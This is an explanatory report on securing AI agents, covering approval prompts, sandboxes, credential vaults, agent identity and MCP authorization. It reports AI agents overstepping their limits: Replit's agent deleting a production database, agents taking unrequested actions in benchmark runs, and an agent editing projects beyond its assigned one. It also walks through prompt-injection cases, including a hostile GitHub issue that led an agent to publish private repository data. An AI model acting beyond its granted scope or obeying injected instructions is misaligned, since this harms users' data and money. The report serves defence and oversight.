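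These numbers are also evidence that a protective default can last even when people find it fairly annoying. At the time, Claude Code required approval for each action unless the user changed the setting. Anthropic noted, in a passage reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that some of the rise might therefore come from users adjusting the product to their preferences. About four-fifths of new users' sessions still had at least some manual approval. Experienced users removed it more often, as one would expect if prompts irritate people, but many of their sessions still had it too.

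The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of good supervision. A person who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing, while a person using automatic approval has to interrupt it, so some of the increase may be interruptions replacing refusals. People who continue for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start. Most interruptions probably have little to do with safety. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they intervened because an agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

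Wu and colleagues found that developers who granted their agents more autonomy were often less careful with approvals and no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. This suggests that supervision did not simply move from approvals to other checks. Only a fifth of respondents logged or audited what their agents did. Reviewing a record afterwards also takes time. Among Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 42.1% sometimes cut short or skipped reading an agent's displayed reasoning because of time, fatigue or the amount of information.

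When a person should check an agent's work depends largely on whether somebody can undo the action. If a coding agent spoils a file, the programmer can usually restore the previous version, so a check at the end of the task may be enough. The lamp shop can't recall an email containing another customer's address, and it may struggle to recover a refund. A person has to catch mistakes like these beforehand. Approval prompts are an imperfect way to do that, but interrupting the agent will often be too late.

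Approval prompts stop a good share of unwanted actions when people see few of them and understand what they are agreeing to. They are a poor sole safeguard, and a default that asks about everything leaves people less attention for the dangerous requests. Wu and colleagues suggest letting low-risk actions run, asking about risky ones and forbidding some altogether. They also suggest that prompts preview what an action will change. Developers in their survey who inspected line-by-line comparisons of code changes were less likely to approve destructive commands without a close look, though nobody has yet shown that previews would make others more careful.

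### What a sandbox assumes

A sandbox limits what an agent can do even when nobody is paying attention. If the lamp shop's agent ran in an environment that contained only the returns policy and could connect only to the mailbox and Stripe, it could not read the accounts folder, no matter what a hostile email told it to do or how tired the programmer was. The limit also holds when the model makes a mistake. This is the main reason to prefer a sandbox to a human or model reviewer for any action the agent never needs to take.

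That protection depends on all of the agent's actions passing through the sandbox, including those of the tools it calls. A local MCP server, which runs as a separate program, may be outside it. The sandbox software also has to work as intended. Somebody has to draw the boundary in the right place, and people tend to widen it for convenience. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company's production database, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a configuration that let the agent write to live systems during development work. An agent can also access any credentials inside the boundary.

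Even a perfectly built sandbox can't prevent misuse of the access an agent needs for its job. The refund agent has to issue refunds and send email. If a customer persuades it to refund an order that doesn't qualify, the money leaves through the permitted connection to Stripe. If it puts one customer's details into a reply to another, it uses the mailbox as its permissions allow. The shop could reduce the damage by limiting the size of refunds or requiring approval for large ones, but it can't set either rule through file and network settings.

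This kind of failure also doesn't require an attacker. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a benchmark that measured how often agents take harmless-looking steps that nobody requested, across 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. Claude Code took no such steps when the instructions stated the authorized scope, but took them in 17.1% of runs when the researchers removed that statement. Products that usually continue without asking, including Claude Code and Codex, had substantially higher rates than OpenHands, an agent framework that asks before continuing. An approval step can catch such actions because a person can compare the proposed action with what they wanted, while a sandbox only limits what the agent can reach. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees had given an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change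 one project, and it changed others as well without breaking any rule.

Approvals and sandboxes can therefore compensate for each other's weaknesses, but people are also less cautious about approvals when they believe a sandbox is protecting them. In the same survey, 82.2% of respondents were more willing to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment, and three interviewees said they paid less attention there. This is sensible if the sandbox is strict, but a user who mistakes a product's loose default sandbox for a strict one may be less protected than they would be with careful manual approval.

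### Protections in OpenClaw-style agents

This problem is harder for personal agents, because people install them to work across many files, accounts and services. OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025, runs on the user's machine, where it can work with local files, email, calendars and web services, and run shell commands. It can also extend itself with skills, which are packages of instructions, and sometimes code, published by other people. By May 2026, more than 360,000 GitHub users had bookmarked it.

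In May 2026, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues compared OpenClaw with three similar agents, checking for protections that operating systems have used for decades (*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, 2026). They reasoned that an agent's runtime should treat its model the way an operating system treats a user who might do anything. They chose the most popular project of each type: OpenClaw for broad functionality, Nanobot for a small code base, IronClaw for security, and Nvidia's NemoClaw, which runs an existing agent inside a restricted environment.

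NemoClaw had the most complete confinement. It starts the whole agent in a sandbox, limits it to particular file locations, some of them read-only, and filters its network traffic. IronClaw confines individual tools. Tools that the agent calls directly can access the workspace and a list of approved web addresses, but tools that come through an MCP server run outside this sandbox. IronClaw's permission system has four broad permissions. OpenClaw and Nanobot had no comparable network filtering. Nanobot's small code base is easier for an expert to inspect, but its size doesn't confine the agent.

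None of the four separated the data from different tools, so a prompt injection in a web page could influence what the agent did next with a trusted tool. The agents' setup files usually included security advice for the model, but as with the instruction files for coding agents, the advice worked only if the model followed it.

Pirch and colleagues concluded that running these agents securely takes detailed knowledge of the system and careful configuration. Most people who install a personal assistant have neither the knowledge nor much reason to acquire it, so the default settings matter more for them than for professional developers. Stronger defaults were technically possible by May 2026, since NemoClaw could put an existing agent in a sandbox without rebuilding it. But users had to know about NemoClaw and choose to install it, whereas OpenClaw's default settings came with every installation.

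### Research on the controls that companies ship

Vendors choose among these controls with surprisingly little research to guide them. Wang and colleagues compared 21 products with 59 academic papers, as of April 2026, and counted how many products and papers used each of five ways to keep an agent within its user's wishes:

| Control | Products, of 21 | Papers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Limits on scope, such as permitted folders | 16 | 4 |
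| Approval of individual actions | 15 | 5 |
| Rules written in advance | 14 | 13 |
| Labels for trusted and untrusted data | 0 | 8 |
| Automatic checks against the user's original request | 0 | 5 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers neglect the controls companies deploy and concentrate on ones nobody ships. Their figures support this for approvals and limits on scope, but not for rules written in advance, which were common in products and had more papers than any other control. The gap may still be wider than these counts suggest, because much of the research on such rules proposes formal policy languages that ordinary users would struggle to write. Rashidi's July 2026 review of 39 papers on the security of coding agents repeats the finding that deployed oversight mechanisms are barely represented in research, but takes it from Wang and colleagues rather than from an independent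 count.

Wang and colleagues also interpret the zeros in the table as evidence that companies converged on human control because experience had shown it to be more reliable than any automatic method. Within four months, Anthropic had made a model the default reviewer in Claude Code. The convergence may have reflected what models could do in early 2026, or what risks vendors would then accept, more than a settled judgment about human oversight.

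Research on approvals has grown since the April count. Yan's experiment appeared in August 2026, the study by Salerno and colleagues in October, and the survey by Wu and colleagues in November. These studies rely on a simulation, interviews and questionnaires, which cannot show how often people using real agents approve something harmful. Vendors could better measure this because their products record each request and its answer.

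## Vaults, tokens and agent identity

A sandbox on the lamp shop's computer could keep the refund agent out of the accounts folder, but the shop's money is at Stripe. Stripe's servers let any program with a valid key do whatever that key permits. So the shop also has to decide where to keep the key, what it should permit and when it should stop working.

### Five ways to give an agent access

A configuration file, an environment variable and a vault are places to keep a secret, while "static" and "short-lived" describe how long a token works. Builders can combine them. The shop could keep a static key in a vault, for example, or a short-lived token in a file. For the refund agent, the usual arrangements compare as follows:

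| Arrangement | Who can read the secret | What it reaches | How long it works | How the shop revokes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key pasted into a file | Programs under the same user account, and anyone with a copy of the file | Whatever the key permits | Until somebody cancels it | Cancel it at Stripe and replace every copy |
| Environment variable | The agent's program and, usually, any program it starts | Whatever the key permits | Until somebody cancels it | Cancel it at Stripe, set a new value and restart the agent |
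| Static token | Depends on where the shop keeps it | The permissions chosen when the shop created it | Until its expiry date, if it has one | Cancel it at the provider |
| Short-lived OAuth token | The program that holds it | The permissions an employee approved | Often hours, but software can renew it | Disconnect the agent at the provider |
| Vault with a placeholder | The vault and its proxy | Whatever the stored key permits, at approved addresses | As long as the stored key | Remove it from the vault and cancel it at Stripe |

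Moving the key from a file to an environment variable lets the programmer share the code without sharing the key. Docker, which makes software for running programs in containers, warns against writing secrets into its agent tool's configuration fields, and the tool looks for secrets in environment variables first. An environment variable does little to hide a key from the agent itself, as Goel's test showed. Many projects also load these variables from a file, so the key is in both places.

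A static token can have limited permissions. If the shop gave its agent a restricted Stripe key that allowed only refunds, a thief who copied the key could issue refunds until somebody noticed, but couldn't do anything else with it.

With OAuth, an employee sees a page listing the permissions the agent requests and approves them. The provider then issues an access token that soon expires and, often, a refresh token, which the software uses to get new access tokens without asking the employee again. A stolen access token soon stops working, but a stolen refresh token can last much longer. OSV's *CVE-2026-55837*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a flaw, now fixed, that exposed both kinds of token in an MCP server for the data platform dbt. A thief with both could enter the victim's account immediately and keep getting in after the access token expired.

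A vault with a placeholder is the only one of these arrangements that keeps the secret from the agent's own code. It doesn't make the key expire sooner or reduce its permissions, so an agent that uses a full-access key through a vault still has full access.

It is harder to say how common each arrangement is. The US National Security Agency (NSA) reports in *Model Context Protocol (MCP): Security Design Considerations* (2026) that many MCP implementations have no authentication and that many keep minimal logs or none, but it gives no counts. Zhou and colleagues tested remote servers from the outside, so they couldn't see where clients keep their keys. VentureBeat states that most production agents still hold their own tokens, which is plausible because setup instructions often begin with pasting in a key. Vendors' documentation describes what products offer but not how customers configure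 them.

### Defaults in Anthropic's and OpenAI's vaults

Anthropic's vaults, which are in beta, each hold the credentials of one end user. A business that builds an agent for its customers creates a vault for each customer and attaches it when starting a session. The system then supplies the credentials automatically. They are available to every agent in the session, but an agent can use an MCP credential only if its own definition lists the matching server.

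The builder must either list the addresses that may receive a secret or choose "unrestricted". Anthropic strongly recommends a list. According to its reference documentation, the unrestricted option leaves the network policy of the agent's environment as the only limit on where the secret can go.

Another setting has a looser default. Builders can restrict the proxy to inserting the secret into a request's headers, where most services expect a key. If they omit the setting, the proxy can also insert it into the body, which carries the request's content. Anthropic describes the body as the broader exposure, because agents often assemble it from the material they are working with. For example, if the refund agent mistakenly copied the placeholder into a note on a refund, the proxy would by default write the real key into the note. OpenAI instructs builders to put the placeholder in a header.

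In an April 2026 review, hi120ki concluded that Anthropic's design eliminates token theft by prompt injection because code in the sandbox cannot access credentials. Anthropic's documentation now describes an exception. Some programs use a stored secret to request a second, temporary token, which arrives in the sandbox unprotected. Anthropic advises builders to request the temporary token themselves and store it in the vault.

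Placeholders also fail with services that require a program to compute a signature from the secret. In such cases, OpenAI advises builders to keep the secret in their own application and give the agent a function that performs the operation. This takes extra work, and a builder in a hurry may give the agent the real key instead.

OpenAI relies on the builder's application to ask the user for access and then store the resulting token. Anthropic's vault accepts a token that the builder has already obtained. Neither arrangement therefore guarantees that the user understood what the agent would do with the token.

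The two products differ in how they cut off access. Anthropic's system periodically rechecks credentials, so archiving or deleting one takes effect in sessions that are already running. Deleting a credential from OpenAI's vault doesn't stop a running session, and a replacement for an environment secret works only in a new session. OpenAI also warns that deletion doesn't revoke the token with its provider. With either vault, the lamp shop would have to cancel a stolen key at Stripe.

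Anthropic can notify the builder when somebody archives or deletes a credential, or when a token fails to renew. These notices don't show what the agent did with the credential. To see that, the builder would need the session transcript, which Anthropic keeps until the builder deletes it, or records from the service the credential gives access to.

### AWS AgentCore Identity and Microsoft Entra Agent ID

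Amazon Web Services (AWS) combines a vault with a directory of agents in AgentCore Identity. Each agent gets its own directory entry, according to AWS's *Key features and benefits*. AWS's *Identity terminology* states that only the combination of agent and user that obtained a credential can use it. If the lamp shop's owner connected a mailbox, the same agent couldn't use that connection while working for an employee. The vault checks every request separately, even from callers in the same trusted system. AWS says this is necessary to protect users' data from malicious or misbehaving agent code.

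When an agent needs access that its user hasn't approved, AWS's toolkit raises an error so that the builder's program can ask for consent. Once the user agrees, the function documented in AWS's *Identity* returns the access token to the agent's code. The builder can keep the token away from the model by using it only in a request header, but a compromised program or a careless log entry could expose it. The placeholder designs largely prevent this kind of exposure.

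Companies use Microsoft Entra to manage employees' accounts, and Entra Agent ID extends it to agents. A developer creates a blueprint, which can create agent identities. An agent identity has no credentials of its own, so the blueprint obtains tokens for it if a user or administrator has consented.

Microsoft gives new agent identities limited permissions inherited from their blueprint, a much more restrictive starting point than a copied employee key. The agent, its owner or its sponsor can request more, but Microsoft blocks a set of high-risk permissions for agents.

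The defaults for logging and consent are less developed. Microsoft acknowledges that audit logs don't distinguish agent identities from other identities by default. An investigator may therefore need extra information to tell an agent's action from another program's. The workflow for requesting an administrator's consent also doesn't work correctly for agents, so users have to contact the administrator themselves.

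Sharing a blueprint also concentrates risk. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) points out that the blueprint holds the authentication credentials, so anyone who steals them may be able to act as every agent created from it.

### Misuse of permitted actions

If the lamp shop put its Stripe key in a vault, it would be much harder for an attacker to steal the key with a hostile email. But a vault, like a sandbox, can't prevent misuse of the access an agent needs for its job. The proxy would attach the key to any refund request the agent sent, including an unjustified one.

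Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, describes a hypothetical procurement agent that causes damage without anyone stealing anything. A team with a tight deadline lets it use an existing account with broad purchasing rights. Within two weeks, the agent has approved purchases outside company policy, renewed contracts at outdated prices and changed suppliers' bank details. All of this could have happened even if a vault had kept the account's password secret. Narrower permissions would have prevented some of the damage, since an agent that raises orders has no need to edit bank details, but they would not have stopped it from renewing a contract at the wrong price if renewals were part of its job.

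### The GitHub MCP server

Researchers at Invariant Labs demonstrated the same problem in May 2025 with a real product, GitHub's MCP server, which lets agents read and change the repositories where GitHub stores software projects. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes their test with an account that had both public and private repositories.

Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, in a public repository. The researchers filed one containing instructions for an agent. When the user asked Claude Desktop to look at the open issues, the agent followed those instructions. It read the user's private repositories and published some of their contents in the public one, including the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

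heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could reach the private data because it worked through the user's account. Nobody stole a token, and the server's code had no bug. The NSA later used the case as an example of blanket access, in which tools may be able to read and write across private and public repositories rather than only in particular ones.

Claude Desktop asked for approval of each tool call by default, so an attentive user could have stopped the agent. But the researchers suspected that many users choose "always allow", according to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*. Only the token's limits would have protected a user who had done so.

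GitHub didn't require users to grant this much access. In a July 2025 copy of its setup instructions, it told them to "enable the permissions that you feel comfortable granting your AI tools". A user could have created a token for one repository, but anyone who wanted the agent to work across several projects had a reason to grant broader access.

Invariant Labs recommended giving an agent access only to the repositories it needs, but conceded that ordinary token permissions can be too rigid. It proposed a rule limiting each session to one repository. Invariant sells software that enforces such rules, but the reasoning holds without it, because an agent confined to the public repository couldn't have read the private ones.

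GitHub has since added several protections, and they address different parts of the problem:

- In August 2025, GitHub introduced scanning for leaked secrets in tool calls that involve public repositories. Such a scan can catch a password or token, but a salary doesn't look like either.
- In September 2025, GitHub added OAuth with short-lived credentials. These reduce the value of a stolen token, but the agent in the demonstration was using a valid one.
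- In December 2025, GitHub began removing invisible characters and hidden text from issues and pull requests by default. An instruction written in plain view can still get through.
- The same release added a lockdown mode, which withholds content in public repositories from people who lack permission to change the code. This comes closest to the demonstrated problem, but users have to turn it on.

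In January 2026, GitHub started hiding tools that a user's older-style token doesn't permit, mainly to reduce clutter and errors. Hiding tools doesn't help if the token permits too much. For OAuth connections, the server can request further permissions when a tool needs them, so a user can start with narrow access and widen it later, although each request adds a prompt that somebody has to read.

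### Does an agent act as its user, as itself or as a delegate?

In the GitHub demonstration, the agent acted as its user. If the refund agent signed in as the lamp shop's owner, it could likewise do whatever the owner could, and Stripe would record its refunds as the owner's. This is easy to set up, and it makes some sense while the owner is watching and takes responsibility for the result.

The shop could instead give the agent its own account, limited to reading orders and issuing refunds. The agent could then work overnight, and the records would show which refunds it had issued. But somebody still has to answer for its mistakes. Bradshaw argues that every agent needs a named sponsor and a defined mandate as well as credentials.

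Separate accounts create another problem when several people can instruct the same agent. Suppose a weekend assistant at the lamp shop is allowed to read orders but not issue refunds. If the agent can issue refunds and takes instructions from the assistant, the assistant can get one issued by asking the agent. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, because the agent uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

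Delegation can prevent this by allowing an action only if both the user and the agent have permission. For example, the owner might have permission to read orders, issue refunds and change bank details, while the agent can only read orders and issue refunds. When the agent works for the owner, it can do both but can't change the bank details. When it works for the assistant, who can't issue refunds, it can only read orders.

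AWS added a form of delegation in April 2026. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange* (2026) describes how a developer can exchange a user's token for a narrower one intended for a single service. The new token identifies both the user and the agent, so the service can record both. The user isn't asked for additional consent, which saves a prompt, but they may not know exactly which services the agent is accessing on their behalf.

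Delegation also depends on someone setting limits on what the token covers. In the GitHub demonstration, a delegated token that covered all of the user's repositories would have left the private ones just as exposed. It would have made the agent's part in the leak easier to trace, but wouldn't have prevented the leak.

The problem gets harder when one agent passes work to another. Trent (2026), in *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not*, asks whose token reaches the final system. If the lamp shop's refund agent asked a bookkeeping agent to update the accounts, the accounting service might receive only the bookkeeping agent's token. It could not then check whether the employee who started the task was allowed to make the change.

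### Standards for agent identity

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) put some of these questions to the industry in a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. NIST asked how companies should identify agents, what information an agent's identity should include and how AI agents differ from other software agents. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

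A group at the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, told NIST in March that people and agents expect more detailed control than identity systems currently provide. The group said the underlying infrastructure was still maturing.

NIST staff have since begun a series of blog posts on the subject. In *Back to the Future*, published in August, Fisher and Galluzzo (2026) argued for a strong identity foundation for agents. Booth and colleagues (2026) followed on 27 October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. These posts can guide vendors but don't oblige them to change a default.

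The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) can influence defaults more directly, because developers build on their specification and SDKs. On 22 August 2026, they made agent identity one of five priorities in *The New MCP Roadmap*. They describe the current authorization system as "built around a person approving access in a browser". They argue that this suits someone using an interactive application, but that more and more callers are agents running in the cloud, sometimes for a user who isn't present. The maintainers want servers to recognize these agents without "pasted API keys and long-lived tokens".

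Their plan relies mostly on standards from outside MCP. With Workload Identity Federation, the cloud platform that runs an agent would issue the agent a short-lived digital identity, which an MCP server could check. A format called ID-JAG would let a company's login system authorize an application to use an MCP server on an employee's behalf. Demonstrating Proof of Possession, or DPoP, ties a token to a private key held by the caller, so a thief who copied only the token couldn't use it.

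When the roadmap appeared, DPoP had been an internet standard since 2023, but its MCP version was still in testing, according to *From Humans at the Screen to Processes in the Cloud*, a commentary on the roadmap. ID-JAG and the MCP proposal for Workload Identity Federation were both drafts. The commentary sensibly proposes counting the shift to agent identities as a failure if mainstream servers are still passing along users' credentials after another two or three versions of the specification.

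Companies can already use Model Context Protocol's Enterprise-Managed Authorization, in which an organization grants access to MCP servers through its central login system and employees find the servers connected when they first sign in. Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026) describes the underlying approach, Cross App Access, as shifting authorization from the individual to the organization. Employees no longer have to judge a series of consent pages, and an administrator can withdraw access centrally. But an administrator who grants too much access does so for everyone at once. The arrangement also requires a central login system and someone to run it, and a small business may have neither.

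## The Model Context Protocol and the servers built on it

The lamp shop has no central login system. If its programmer moves the refund tool to a remote MCP server, the tool will have no login unless the programmer adds one, which the MCP specification does not require. The specification's first version had no rules on authorization, and all four later versions have made it optional.

### What "must", "should" and "may" mean in a specification

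Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) uses a few ordinary words in a strict sense, but only when they appear in capital letters. The definitions come from BCP 14, a document that many internet standards share. MUST marks an absolute requirement, so a product that ignores it doesn't conform. SHOULD marks a recommendation, which builders can set aside if they have a good reason and have weighed the consequences. MAY and OPTIONAL mark a choice left to the builder.

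One principle in the MCP specification is that "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but this is not a formal requirement because "must" is in lower case. The maintainers acknowledge that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". They recommend, with a capitalized SHOULD, that builders create their own consent steps and access controls. A draft overview of the July 2026 version keeps this wording.

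The limit the maintainers describe is real for consent, because a server that receives a refund request can't see whether anybody clicked "approve" in the application that sent it. A login is easier to enforce, because the token travels with the request and the server can refuse a request without one. The maintainers could have made logins a MUST for remote servers, and outsiders could have tested which servers complied.

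### How a remote server checks its callers

The current method, in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), builds on OAuth. If the lamp shop adopted it for the refund server, an employee's first connection would go roughly as follows:

1. The employee's chat assistant, acting as the MCP client, contacts the refund server without a token.
2. The server refuses the request and tells the client how to find its authorization server, the service that handles logins and issues tokens.
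3. The client identifies itself to the authorization server, which needs to know which application is asking and where to send its reply.
4. A browser window opens. The employee logs in and approves the permissions that the client requests.
5. The authorization server sends back a one-time code, and the client exchanges it for an access token.
6. The client attaches the token to every later request. The refund server checks that the token is valid and that it was meant for this server.

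The shop can also skip all of this, because authorization is OPTIONAL. A remote server that does support authorization SHOULD follow the method above, and many details within that method are MUSTs. For example, the server must reject an expired token, and the client must never put a token in the query part of a web address.

A server without a login can therefore conform to the specification. Its page on tools requires servers to implement access controls, but it doesn't prescribe a login, and a server that only offers public documentation may not need one. A server that checks a static key goes against a recommendation but doesn't break a requirement. The strict requirements apply to builders who use OAuth.

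Local servers SHOULD NOT use this method. They take credentials from their environment instead. In January, Stack Overflow (2026) described such a setup for developers, in which an environment variable holds an API key and there is no explicit authentication between client and server. The specification does not cover how the server proves its identity to the services it calls, though Stack Overflow warned readers that they "darn well need" a way to do it.

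Readers have drawn opposite conclusions from these layers of optional and mandatory rules. Mohiuddin's draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force claims that the specification has no normative security requirements, but the authorization rules contain dozens of MUSTs. Zhou and colleagues say the March 2025 version makes OAuth mandatory for logins over HTTP, but that version makes authorization optional and only recommends its OAuth method. Developers in a hurry may well misread the rules too.

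### Five versions of the authorization rules

| Version | Authorization | Main change | How an unknown client identifies itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | Not in the specification | Builders may agree on their own methods | No rule |
| 26 March 2025 | Optional | First method based on OAuth | Automatic registration recommended |
| 18 June 2025 | Optional | Each token works for one server only | Automatic registration recommended |
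| 25 November 2025 | Optional | Clients should request only the permissions they need | Published identity file recommended, automatic registration allowed |
| 28 July 2026 | Optional | Clients check which login service replied | Published identity file recommended, automatic registration deprecated |

When Anthropic released MCP in late November 2024, Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2024) stated that the maintainers were considering ways to add authentication and authorization later. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that they had designed MCP for a single application connecting to a server on the same machine, where requiring a login would add little. But the launch version also let servers communicate over a network. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) records that the March 2025 version replaced an earlier network transport. So for about four months after the release,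 builders could put a server on the internet with no official guidance on how to check who was connecting to it.

The March 2025 Model Context Protocol specification added OAuth for authorization. In its main example, the MCP server also acted as the authorization server, so a developer who followed it had to run a login service as well as the tools. In June, the maintainers separated the two roles so that an MCP server could rely on a login service run by someone else.

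The June version of the Model Context Protocol also limited where a token works. The client has to name the server it wants a token for, and that server must reject tokens meant for any other. A server also must not forward its caller's token to another service. The lamp shop's refund server, for example, couldn't forward an employee's token to Stripe and would need separate credentials for Stripe. Without these limits, a token for a harmless service might also give access to a sensitive one.

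The November 2025 version changed how clients identify themselves. An application like Claude can't know every MCP server in advance, so in March the maintainers had strongly recommended dynamic client registration, which lets an unfamiliar program register itself automatically. In Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025), they instead preferred a file that the application's developer publishes at a web address. The authorization server fetches this file, which lists the application's name and the addresses that may receive login replies. An impostor would need control of the web address to change the file.

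The same version sets a default for which permissions a client asks for. Clients should request only what they need, but they often lack the information to determine that. If the server doesn't specify the permissions for a request, the client asks for everything on the server's published list. The maintainers intend that list to cover only basic functions. If a server's author lists every permission instead, the employee will see a consent page asking for all of them.

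The July 2026 changes protect clients that use many login services (authorization servers). A client could confuse one service's reply with another's, so it must now check the sender's name whenever the reply includes one. The services are only encouraged to include the name, though the maintainers expect to require it in future. According to Model Context Protocol, an MCP server may now ask the user for something only while it is handling a request from the client, which was previously a recommendation.

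Over 20 months, then, the maintainers repeatedly tightened how a server should authorize its callers, but never required it to do so.

### Who governs MCP

Anthropic no longer owns the protocol. In December 2025, *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* (Soria Parra, 2025) announced that the company was donating it to a fund under the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. The fund's board decides on budgets, members and new projects, but each project keeps full control of its technical direction (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

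Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced a procedure in July 2025 that lets anyone propose a change to the specification, though each proposal needs a sponsor among the maintainers. A group of Core Maintainers meets every two weeks to discuss and vote on proposals. Above them, Lead Maintainers can veto any decision and can appoint or remove Core Maintainers. Model Context Protocol compares their role to a "Benevolent Dictator for Life". Only Lead Maintainers can propose amendments to the governance rules, and each amendment needs the support of two-thirds of the Core Maintainers, according to Model Context Protocol.

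Maintainers serve as individuals rather than as company representatives, a rule that Model Context Protocol explains as a way to prevent capture by any single organization. In April 2026, however, Den Delimarsky, who works at Anthropic, became a Lead Maintainer (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Anthropic gave the protocol away, but at least one of its employees can still block a change to the authorization rules. Delimarsky may use that power independently of Anthropic, and under the governance rules, Lead Maintainers are expected to explain their reasoning publicly. The process is also more open than most vendors' decisions about defaults, but the businesses and customers who depend on MCP servers have no vote in it.

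### How a new version reaches builders

Many builders get the protocol through an SDK, so the official SDKs largely determine how quickly a change to the specification reaches them.

The maintainers froze the July 2026 version on 21 May and gave SDK teams ten weeks to test it. On release day, Model Context Protocol (2026) announced that the TypeScript, Python, Go and C# SDKs supported it. The maintainers expect these Tier 1 SDKs to have new features ready by release. They also now require a matching test in a shared suite before a proposal that changes the standard can become final, and they score the official SDKs against that suite.

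SDKs spread client-side safeguards more easily than server-side ones. If a few popular chat applications adopt a new client-side check, most of their users are protected after the next update. A server-side safeguard requires thousands of operators to update their own servers. An SDK can also include code for logins without turning them on. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) criticizes the SDK documentation for offering no mechanism that makes authentication the default on networked servers, and reports that the usual one-line setup command produces a server that anyone can call.

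A new version of the protocol can also make a safeguard easier to build. Supabase, a database company, wanted its MCP tools to ask users for confirmation, but the old design made this difficult for a server that kept no memory of each connection. In the July 2026 version, the server can return a question, and the client repeats the original call with the user's answer. Supabase's head of product, Inian Parameshwaran, said the company's tools could now ask users to confirm the cost of a new project or a query that would delete data.

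### How live servers check their callers

In Zhou and colleagues' survey, 40.55% of remote servers had no authentication, 29.00% used static tokens or API keys, and 30.45% used OAuth, the recommended method. Even among the servers with authentication, only about half used OAuth.

The researchers searched two catalogues of internet-connected machines, found 28,715 candidate addresses, and sent each one MCP's opening message. An MCP server's expected reply came back from 7,973 of them. A manual check of 100 found one mistake, so the identification seems reliable. But the researchers counted addresses rather than services, and some services had several addresses. When they later examined 1,118 of the OAuth servers, they discarded 387 as redundant. The survey also didn't cover servers on private networks. Since most of the unauthenticated servers that the researchers sampled looked like tests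 or demonstrations, the 40.55% figure greatly overstates the share of sensitive services left open.

Using OAuth didn't guarantee a secure login. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. They chose only servers that offered automatic registration, because manual registration would have taken too long. They also had to leave out 316 servers that restricted access to particular organizations, and those servers may well have been better protected. We therefore can't infer from this sample how many of all 2,428 OAuth servers have flaws.

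Flaws are common in OAuth systems. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 97 of 100 OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed. The flaws differ in severity. At 72 of the 119 servers, the consent page didn't show where the login reply would go, which makes a deception harder to notice but isn't enough to compromise an account. Other flaws could lead to account takeover, especially in combination. The researchers did not access real users' data, so their results show weaknesses rather than actual thefts.

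The most common flaw came from automatic registration. At 114 of the 119 servers, an anonymous program could register any address to receive login replies. The specification requires authorization servers to check that a reply goes to a registered address, but a reply to an attacker's address will pass that check if the attacker has registered it first. The maintainers had recommended automatic registration in March 2025 because registering by hand would create friction for users. Zhou and colleagues think developers chose it because it was convenient and came with ready-made OAuth software. If so, the specification and the software together spread a risky practice among developers who were trying to protect their servers.

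Of the same 119 servers, 81 accepted logins without PKCE or with a weak form of it. PKCE is a one-time proof that the program redeeming a login code is the one that requested it. The specification requires MCP clients to use PKCE, but an attacker can use a client that doesn't, so PKCE protects users only if the authorization server refuses requests that lack it.

### Why the share without OAuth is 70% in one study and 92% in another

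Padilla's study, published in August 2026, found that 380 of 414 audited servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth. The equivalent figure in Zhou and colleagues' survey is 69.55%, which combines servers with no authentication and those with static tokens or keys. Servers may have changed between the two studies, but differences in method alone could produce a gap this large.

Padilla searched eleven places, including code-sharing sites, package registries and platforms where hobbyists host projects, and confirmed 640 servers over four scans in July 2026. The audit excluded servers that returned an authentication error to the opening message. A well-protected OAuth server usually returns that error, so the audit left out many of the servers most likely to have OAuth.

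Suppose there are 1,000 servers, of which 300 use OAuth and 700 don't. A complete count would find that 70% lack OAuth. If 240 of the servers that use OAuth reject the auditor's opening message and drop out of the audit, 760 servers remain, and 700 of those, or 92%, lack OAuth. Both percentages could therefore describe similar populations, though these numbers are invented and Padilla doesn't report how many servers dropped out for this reason.

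The 91.8% of servers that Padilla counts as lacking OAuth includes some that check a static token or a key, although Padilla at one point calls them "unauthenticated". In the third scan, Padilla separately counted servers whose tools anyone could use without a credential and found 106 of 464, or about 23%. That is well below the 40.55% in Zhou and colleagues' survey, even though Padilla's headline figure is higher.

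The open servers can still be dangerous. Across the 640 servers, Padilla counted 687 tools that appeared to run shell commands without requiring authentication. Padilla identified these tools largely from their names, descriptions and input formats. A single server can offer many of them, so the number of exposed machines may be much smaller than 687. Padilla worked alone and acknowledges that the automated findings need further calibration.

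### Why older practices persist

A running server adopts a new version of the specification only after its operator installs a newer SDK, adapts the code and tests the result. The July 2026 version made updating harder than usual by removing the opening handshake and the sessions that some servers relied on. Operators may also see little reason to hurry while older servers keep working. The new rules require clients to accept an older server's replies when they lack one of the new fields.

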